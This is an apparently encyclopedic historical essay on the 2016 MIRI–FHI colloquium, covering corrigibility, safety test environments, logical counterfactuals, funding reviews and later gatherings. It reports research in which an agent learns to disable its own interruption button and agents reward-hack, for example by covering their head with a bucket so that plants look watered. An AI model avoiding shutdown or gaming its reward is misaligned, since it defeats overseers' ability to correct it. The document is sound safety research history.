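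None of this refutes the off-switch theorem. Carey agreed that it holds if the robot's prior and reward function contain no errors, but objected that people need an off switch when other safeguards have failed. He wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that would work even if the rest of the system had serious mistakes. The robot would have a slight incentive to keep it. He thought it "quite feasible" to describe such a system within CIRL. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had also listed the effects of a wrong model as future work, so the two sides disagreed less about the mathematics than about how much of a robot's design one can trust to be right. Carey has the better case on that question, at least for an emergency switch.

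Even with a correct model, the robot can have too little evidence. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies cases in which the best actions for one goal are also among the best for another. Suppose only one action is best for the first goal, while that action and one other are tied for best for the second. A robot that starts with even odds and sees the shared action will raise its probability for the first goal only to 2/3, even if the human never errs. To be understood, humans have to do something other than pursue the goal efficiently, as in the paperclip example.

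### Test environments for safety

The most concrete product of the colloquium was a set of environments for OpenAI Gym, a public collection of simulated tasks on which researchers train and compare reinforcement learning agents. The environments covered topics such as interruptibility and semi-supervised learning, in which a system gets feedback on only part of what it does. According to MIRI, Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Jessica Taylor helped start the project through ideas and conversation. The attendees who helped develop the environments were Rafael Cosman, Owain Evans, Sune Jakobsen, Stuart Armstrong, Tom Everitt and David Krueger. Participants also discussed an environment to test whether an agent has a low impact on its surroundings, but MIRI did not report that anyone built it.

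This was the kind of collaboration the hosts had wanted. Olah and Amodei led the rival "Concrete Problems" agenda, Taylor led MIRI's machine learning agenda, and Armstrong and Everitt had given two of the most theoretical talks. MIRI's annual review again mentions that MIRI helped put the environments together with researchers from other institutions. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, by Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), provides outside confirmation that the environments existed, noting that Gym contained "a few safety tasks". All were variants of cart-pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart.

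*AI Safety Gridworlds* was DeepMind's larger collection of such tests. Two of its authors, Jan Leike and Tom Everitt, had spoken at the colloquium. Each of its nine environments is a small grid on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent learns from a reward it can see, but researchers judge it by a performance score that is hidden from it and also takes safety into account.

In the off-switch environment, the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. The direct route crosses a square that has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the episode ends after 100 steps. A button off the direct route disables this interruption. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the environment, gives 8 steps for the direct route and 12 for the detour to the button. Going directly earns 42 or −100, an average of −29, while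 pressing the button guarantees 38. The hidden score counts only episodes without an interruption, so the direct route scores higher on it, with 42 against 38.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow ignored the interruptions and went straight for the goal. A2C learns from the results of its own behaviour, including interruptions, so it learns to avoid being interrupted. Rainbow estimates what the best actions would earn if nothing stopped the agent from taking them, so interruptions do not count against the direct route. Armstrong and DeepMind's Laurent Orseau had predicted this difference in earlier theoretical work. But to get the result, the team had to change Rainbow's code so that it learned from the action the interruption forced on it rather than the one it had chosen.

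Rainbow's indifference to being stopped differs from the corrigibility of the off-switch game, because Rainbow infers nothing about what people want when it is stopped. The same way of learning was a handicap in another environment, where an agent can drink whisky for a bonus of 5 points but then moves at random most of the time and struggles to reach a prize worth 50. Rainbow drank the whisky because it valued the route as if it could still walk straight afterwards. A version that learned from its actual behaviour avoided the whisky. In four other environments, both A2C and Rainbow earned high rewards by behaving badly, for example by putting a bucket over the agent's head so that all the tomatoes it was supposed to water looked watered.

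No source says that the Gridworlds grew out of the Gym project. Leike and colleagues mentioned the Gym tasks as earlier, narrower work and did not mention the colloquium. They worked with Max Harms and others at MIRI to develop one environment, in which a supervisor is sometimes absent, and thanked Christiano and Evans for feedback. DeepMind's *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* presents the project as part of a shift towards empirical testing and cites "Concrete Problems" as an example. The projects therefore share people and a purpose, which makes some influence plausible. The Gridworlds were still in use in 2026, when *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* used text versions of them to test language models, which are given the grid and the available actions but no explanation of the goal.

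### Rewards the agent cannot see

Leike and Everitt also led the colloquium's sessions on the theory of CIRL and other games in which an agent does not observe its reward. Participants discussed the risk that an agent might manipulate the human who supplies the reward. This problem is closely related to wireheading, which Everitt's talk had addressed.

Within months, Krueger, Evans, Leike and John Salvatier first presented their work on a related problem at a 2016 NeurIPS workshop. Their paper, *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), studies an agent that collects reward at every step but sees how much only if it accepts a fixed penalty *c*, which represents the time a person spends judging the action. The agent has to decide when seeing the reward is worth the penalty.

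In the simplest version, the agent chooses repeatedly among several slot machines. It should pay to see its winnings for a while and then stop for good, because information is worth less as fewer rounds remain. Deciding when to stop is hard. One more observation rarely changes which machine looks best, so an agent that considers only the next observation concludes too early that looking is pointless. The team's rule estimates the number *m* of further observations that would bring the second-best machine level with the best. The agent pays only if

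*c m < α L*,

where *L* is the loss it expects if it settles on the present favourite and α is an adjustable constant. In tests with low and high costs, the rule never quite beat the best alternative but coped better with the change in cost. In tasks with many states, an agent can also save money by not asking about states it will visit whatever it does, such as the opening position in chess. The experiments were small, and Krueger and colleagues warned against treating them as a rigorous comparison.

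Work at the colloquium suggests a link to the paper. Leike led the sessions on unobserved rewards, and Krueger and Evans worked on the Gym environments, which included learning from partial feedback as a topic. But the paper's acknowledgements do not mention the event. They thank six people for discussions, including Taylor, and credit a 2015 Future of Life Institute grant that supported Krueger, Evans and Salvatier. The idea might have come from the colloquium or from a project already under way. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) developed it further and cited the 2016 paper as its origin.

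### Beliefs that people can check

Other participants discussed how a powerful AI system could justify its beliefs to people unable to follow its reasoning. MIRI mentioned two tools from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. In an interactive proof, a checker with limited computing power questions a powerful prover until a false claim would almost certainly have been exposed. A probabilistically checkable proof is written so that a checker can probably detect any error by reading a few randomly chosen parts.

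A simple example shows how the first can work. A colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical to them, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and then asks the friend whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, the friend could only guess, with less than a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. Twenty correct answers in a row can therefore convince the colour-blind person that the colours differ, even though they can't see the difference.

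This works because the claim is exact and the checker can set a test that a false claim cannot reliably pass. Somebody would first have to turn a forecast about the economy, or a judgement that a plan is safe, into a claim of that kind. MIRI named none of the participants in these discussions and reported no result from them. It did report "some progress" in clarifying how to train systems that explain an AI's actions to a human overseer, but again gave no details.

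### Logical counterfactuals

The theorists also worked on logical counterfactuals, the problem of what a program should conclude about outputs it will not give. They started from Jessica Taylor's memoryless Cartesian environments. In these, an agent interacts with its surroundings only through its observations and actions, and it chooses each action based only on its current observation. An agent and its exact copies can then count as one agent that acts several times without knowing which time it is.

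The prisoner's dilemma between copies becomes easier in this form. Suppose the opponent chooses its move by running a copy of the agent's program, and the agent cares only about its own score in the real game. The agent cannot tell whether it is the real player or the copy, and the two are equally likely. If its program cooperates, it scores 2. If only the real player switched to defecting, the score would rise to 3, and if only the copy did, it would fall to 0. Defecting therefore scores 1.5 on average, compared with 2 for cooperating. The agent can reach this answer by ordinary causal reasoning, changing one move at a time, without supposing that its whole program gives a different output.

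Taylor proved that any policy that is best when chosen in advance also passes this kind of test. But a policy can pass without being best. For example, an agent might act twice and earn 10 for going left both times, 5 for going right both times and nothing otherwise. A policy of always going right passes, because changing either move alone would reduce the agent's earnings to zero, even though always going left would earn more.

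The approach also requires someone to specify in advance where the copies of the agent are. It does not cover an opponent like Critch's FairBot, which predicts the agent by proving theorems about its code rather than by running a copy. According to MIRI, the participants discussed extending the approach to worlds without a clean boundary around the agent. They also considered letting an agent learn about counterfactuals from "logically past" experience, so that it would rarely have to try risky actions in the real world.

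MIRI reported "new insights" into logical counterfactuals and new accompanying formalisms, but did not describe either or say who had found them. The sessions started from the analysis of memoryless environments that Taylor published in 2016, so they did not produce it. In its annual review, MIRI rated its progress in decision theory that year as modest and said that many results were not yet written up. It singled out one paper, "Cheating Death in Damascus", which summarised the case for functional decision theory, MIRI's general framework for such problems. MIRI did not attribute that paper, or any other result on logical counterfactuals, to the colloquium in the review.

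## Did the colloquium build lasting ties?

In its August 2016 recap, MIRI reported that over 50 people from 25 institutions came to the colloquium, and that an average of 15 attended each talk or workshop day. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* gives the same numbers but has 15 people "presenting" each day. This must be an error, because no day had more than three talks.

### About five days each

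The schedule contains 16 days of talks or workshops. At 15 people a day, that makes 240 person-days, or an average of just under five days for each of 50 people. Some people must have attended for much less time. If the count includes MIRI's six researchers and they came every day, they account for 96 of the 240 person-days, and everyone else averaged just over three days. The estimate leaves out the open Mondays and Tuesdays, for which MIRI gave no attendance figures.

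The group probably also changed a good deal from week to week. If each of the four themed weeks had drawn an entirely different group of 15, the total would have been 60 people, and the reported total is not far below that.

The series was easy to join, which may explain how a small non-profit drew people from 25 institutions. But whenever a group changed, its members had to explain the background again to newcomers. A few days is enough for a first conversation, but it is a short time for a logician and a machine learning researcher to learn each other's vocabulary and find a problem they both want to work on.

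MIRI judged that the event had served its purpose well. It had started a number of conversations between researchers who had never interacted or had only talked remotely, and "some new collaborations", which MIRI did not name or count. Attendees gave positive feedback but thought more structure would have helped. For future events, MIRI would mainly compress the schedule and run more focused meetings, like its earlier workshops.

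That is the hosts' own assessment. No participant seems to have published an account of the colloquium, and no independent evaluation appears to be public. No figure for its cost appears to be public either, although MIRI (2016) put its total budget for the year at about $1.75 million.

### Who stayed in touch?

The most obvious candidate for a lasting tie is the one between MIRI and Abram Demski, who was finishing a computer science PhD at the University of Southern California when he attended the colloquium and then accepted a job at MIRI. But MIRI also credited him with significant contributions as a research associate over the previous year, and he had attended its Summer Fellows program that June. The colloquium may have helped, but the year of joint research better explains the job offer. The tie did last, since Demski started in 2017 and later wrote an introduction to MIRI's revised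 theoretical agenda with Scott Garrabrant, another MIRI researcher. That work was in agent foundations, so the hire did little to connect MIRI with machine learning.

Jan Leike's relationship with MIRI also began before the colloquium and grew after it. With MIRI's Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, Leike presented "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" in late June at the 2016 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), a leading AI conference. The conference came only days after the colloquium, too soon for peer review, so the three must already have been working together. Leike soon moved from FHI to DeepMind, and MIRI (2017) announced in its February newsletter that Leike had become one of its research advisers.

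David Krueger helped build the colloquium's test environments and then wrote a paper with Leike and FHI's Owain Evans. Krueger was also an external consultant to FHI in 2016, so the paper could just as easily have come from that work.

MIRI had mixed success in building ties with UC Berkeley that year. It won $75,000 from the university's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity for a project with Stuart Russell and a new postdoctoral researcher on corrigibility, the subject that had interested so many people at the colloquium. But MIRI could not fill the post in time, and it reported that the project was cancelled. Russell then received a grant of about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Andrew Critch began a two-year stint there in early 2017 to help launch its research program, according to MIRI (2017). Russell had been advising MIRI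 before the colloquium, so this tie also began earlier.

In its reviews of 2016 and 2017, MIRI mentions no later joint work with Fern, Dietterich, Ermon, Wellman, Albrecht or Altosaar, the guests it knew least. Private conversations could have influenced their research without being publicly recorded, but most of the documented ties are between people who already knew one another.

### What outside reviewers made of MIRI's research

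In the same year, Open Philanthropy was asking researchers to read MIRI's work. MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months, all on agent foundations. Four technical advisers to Open Philanthropy reviewed the written ones, as did seven outside computer science professors and an outside graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer there, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agent foundations agenda.

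Most reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one paper on computer-checked proofs was a clear exception. Open Philanthropy compared the total output with what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, and gave $500,000 instead. It did not review the AAMLS agenda thoroughly because there was so little work on it.

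One outside professor was enthusiastic about the general area but wrote that MIRI's researchers had "no real computer science sensibilities". In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) replied that MIRI deliberately chose questions that did not suit the established methods of computer science. Soares argued that some deep problems might be awkward for the usual approaches without being especially hard, and that MIRI's most interesting results came from "picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches". This is a reasonable strategy for a small institute, but it makes collaboration harder, because fewer outsiders can judge or add to work that is further from existing subfields.

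Soares traced much of the disagreement to two beliefs. MIRI was more pessimistic than Open Philanthropy's advisers about aligning very capable AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons. MIRI was also more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI came first.

MIRI (2016) called the criticisms reasonable overall but thought the reviewers had underrated two of the papers, both about how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The method in one paper assigns probabilities that follow logical rules. For example, if two claims cannot both be true, their probabilities add up to at most 1. The method in the other learns from patterns. After seeing many digits of π, it should assign equal probabilities to a distant digit being 5 and being 3. Soares agreed that neither paper was compelling alone. However, simple methods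 for achieving the two goals conflicted, and trying to reconcile them led Garrabrant to "logical induction", a single method that achieves both. MIRI released it in September 2016, too late for the outside reviewers to consider.

The reviews also affected how others saw MIRI. In October, four months after the colloquium, a critic commenting on MIRI's fundraising appeal called Open Philanthropy's remarks on MIRI's publications and academic standing "fairly damning". Rob Bensinger, MIRI's research communications manager, answered that a non-profit could do valuable work that academic incentives discourage. He also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had left the paper with Leike out of its review, though it was the only paper MIRI had sent that was written with academic outreach in mind. The critic replied that evidence of good research from "industry involvement, academic endorsement, collaboration"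 was still thin.

The critic also bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next verdict on MIRI's research would be no more favourable, and lost. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, mainly because an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety had reviewed logical induction very positively. Most of its advisers' arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now saw a stronger case that MIRI's research might prove extremely valuable. Logical induction, a piece of pure theory, therefore did more to persuade this funder than the agenda MIRI had designed to appeal to machine learning researchers.

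### MIRI changes its approach

MIRI at first planned to continue its outreach. In its August 2016 strategy, it promised more workshops for "diverse academic audiences" and left open the possibility of another colloquium. MIRI's *September 2016 Newsletter* (2016) reported two workshops. One, on decision theory, was for staff and long-time collaborators, while the other covered three AAMLS topics: environmental goals, impact measures and mild optimization. By November, MIRI had held a second machine learning workshop (MIRI, 2016). Over the year, it ran six research workshops besides those at the colloquium, three on each of its two agendas.

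By March 2017, MIRI considered academic outreach events less important than it had in August 2016. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) then announced a smaller events budget, even though total planned spending was rising to about $2.25 million. MIRI planned more internal research retreats and fewer events like the colloquium. It would concentrate on exchanging ideas with OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI and Open Philanthropy, and it already had a joint research project with DeepMind.

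Part of the reason was "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Amodei and Olah had written with Christiano and three other researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI and Stanford. It came out in June 2016, days after the colloquium ended, and described problems such as harmful side effects and reward hacking in terms familiar to machine learning researchers. Soares thought the paper might mark the point when opinion turned. Some prominent AI researchers had told him they had long shared many of the safety concerns but had only very recently felt comfortable expressing them.

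After "Concrete Problems" appeared, MIRI spent less time on general outreach to AI researchers and more on building collaborations with people it knew at the leading laboratories. In an October question-and-answer session, MIRI (2016) explained that researchers at OpenAI, Google, Berkeley and Oxford were often better placed to reach sceptics and newcomers. If so, MIRI no longer needed to be the host, because better-known institutions were starting to do the work the colloquium had attempted.

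MIRI's staff had also come to think that less time remained before artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. With less time, fewer important new groups would enter the field, and the existing ones would have more influence. On that view, a meeting that introduced 50 people to one another was worth less than a close relationship with two or three laboratories.

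The third change was towards secrecy. MIRI was starting new research that might also help people build AGI, and it planned to keep this work private until at least late 2017. It wanted to avoid speeding up AGI and to spare its researchers from weighing the risks of every result. Because the work was private, outsiders could not join it.

### The end of the machine learning agenda

The three researchers MIRI had assigned to AAMLS soon left. Critch went to the Berkeley centre in early 2017, and by mid-year MIRI had announced the departures of Taylor, who led the agenda, and Patrick LaVictoire. In a personal statement, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*, Taylor traced the agenda to around March 2016, when it had seemed sensible for safety researchers to think more about machine learning.

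Progress had been slow before they left. MIRI classed most AAMLS research under error tolerance and value specification, and rated its progress in each area from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). It had predicted a 3 in both for 2016, but gave itself a 1 for error tolerance and a 2 for value specification. It attributed the lower scores to the early state of the research and the time its staff had spent writing up results and proposals. For 2017, it predicted a 1 in each. At the end of 2018, MIRI still considered the problems highly important but had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other work. It said the researchers had left on good terms.

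Anyone who had become interested in AAMLS at the colloquium therefore had few people at MIRI to work with a year later. The event wasn't at fault, because lasting ties to MIRI depended on someone there continuing the work.

### Other ways of bringing people together

Other programmes of the time left clearer results. Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) co-sponsored a workshop called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" at NIPS 2016, a major machine learning conference. Its five organisers came from Stanford, Berkeley, Cambridge and Toronto, and included Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had spoken at the colloquium. The workshop featured 29 papers, though many of the researchers would probably have done the work anyway, and a list of papers doesn't show whether anyone began working together. But the workshop gave machine learning researchers a place to publish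 on safety at a conference many of them already attended, which the colloquium could not do.

Researchers from FHI and DeepMind met every week and held a monthly seminar that alternated between Oxford and London. At one seminar, Evans led a discussion of CIRL, the framework that had attracted much interest in Berkeley. The best-known product of the partnership was "Safely Interruptible Agents", which Orseau and Armstrong presented at UAI in 2016. Weekly meetings give people time to drop bad ideas and return to good ones, but a colloquium group had only a weekend. The arrangement worked because the two institutions were close together and already had a shared project, so it could not have replaced a first meeting between strangers.

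MIRI's Summer Fellows program is the closest comparison. It brought together 14 people for 16 days, or at most 224 person-days, slightly fewer than the colloquium's 240, but the same 14 people attended throughout. They had four days of training in reasoning skills, two days on MIRI's research agenda and three days of joint research, followed by sessions that included forecasting practice and individual meetings with MIRI's researchers. MIRI had found one full-time and two part-time researchers through the previous year's program. The program was better than the colloquium at producing colleagues for MIRI, partly because it attracted people who were open to becoming colleagues. Participants ranged from undergraduates to assistant professors, and few established machine learning researchers would have spent two weeks on a course about someone else's agenda.

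### Later gatherings

Neither host still does the work it did in 2016. FHI closed in April 2024, after Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later declined to renew its staff's contracts. MIRI changed its mission in 2023, putting policy and public communication ahead of research and seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Malo Bourgon, by then its chief executive, wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction.

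Other organisers now bring theorists and machine learning researchers together. The ILIAD conferences, held in Berkeley since 2024, are about the mathematics of alignment. Tickets are free, and participants propose and lead their own sessions, much as they did in the colloquium's workshops. For August 2025, ILIAD announced a five-day meeting of more than 100 researchers. Confirmed participants included Garrabrant and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who studies how neural networks learn. For August 2026, ILIAD announced plans for 150 to 200 people and a programme that included agent foundations and methods for supervising advanced AI. Attending all five days takes about as long as the average participant spent at the colloquium, but everyone is there at the same time.

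The Alignment Workshops run by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, are shorter and more structured. The *San Diego Alignment Workshop* lasted two days in December 2025, immediately before NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), and combined expert talks with group discussions and time for one-on-one conversations. Its programme committee included researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.
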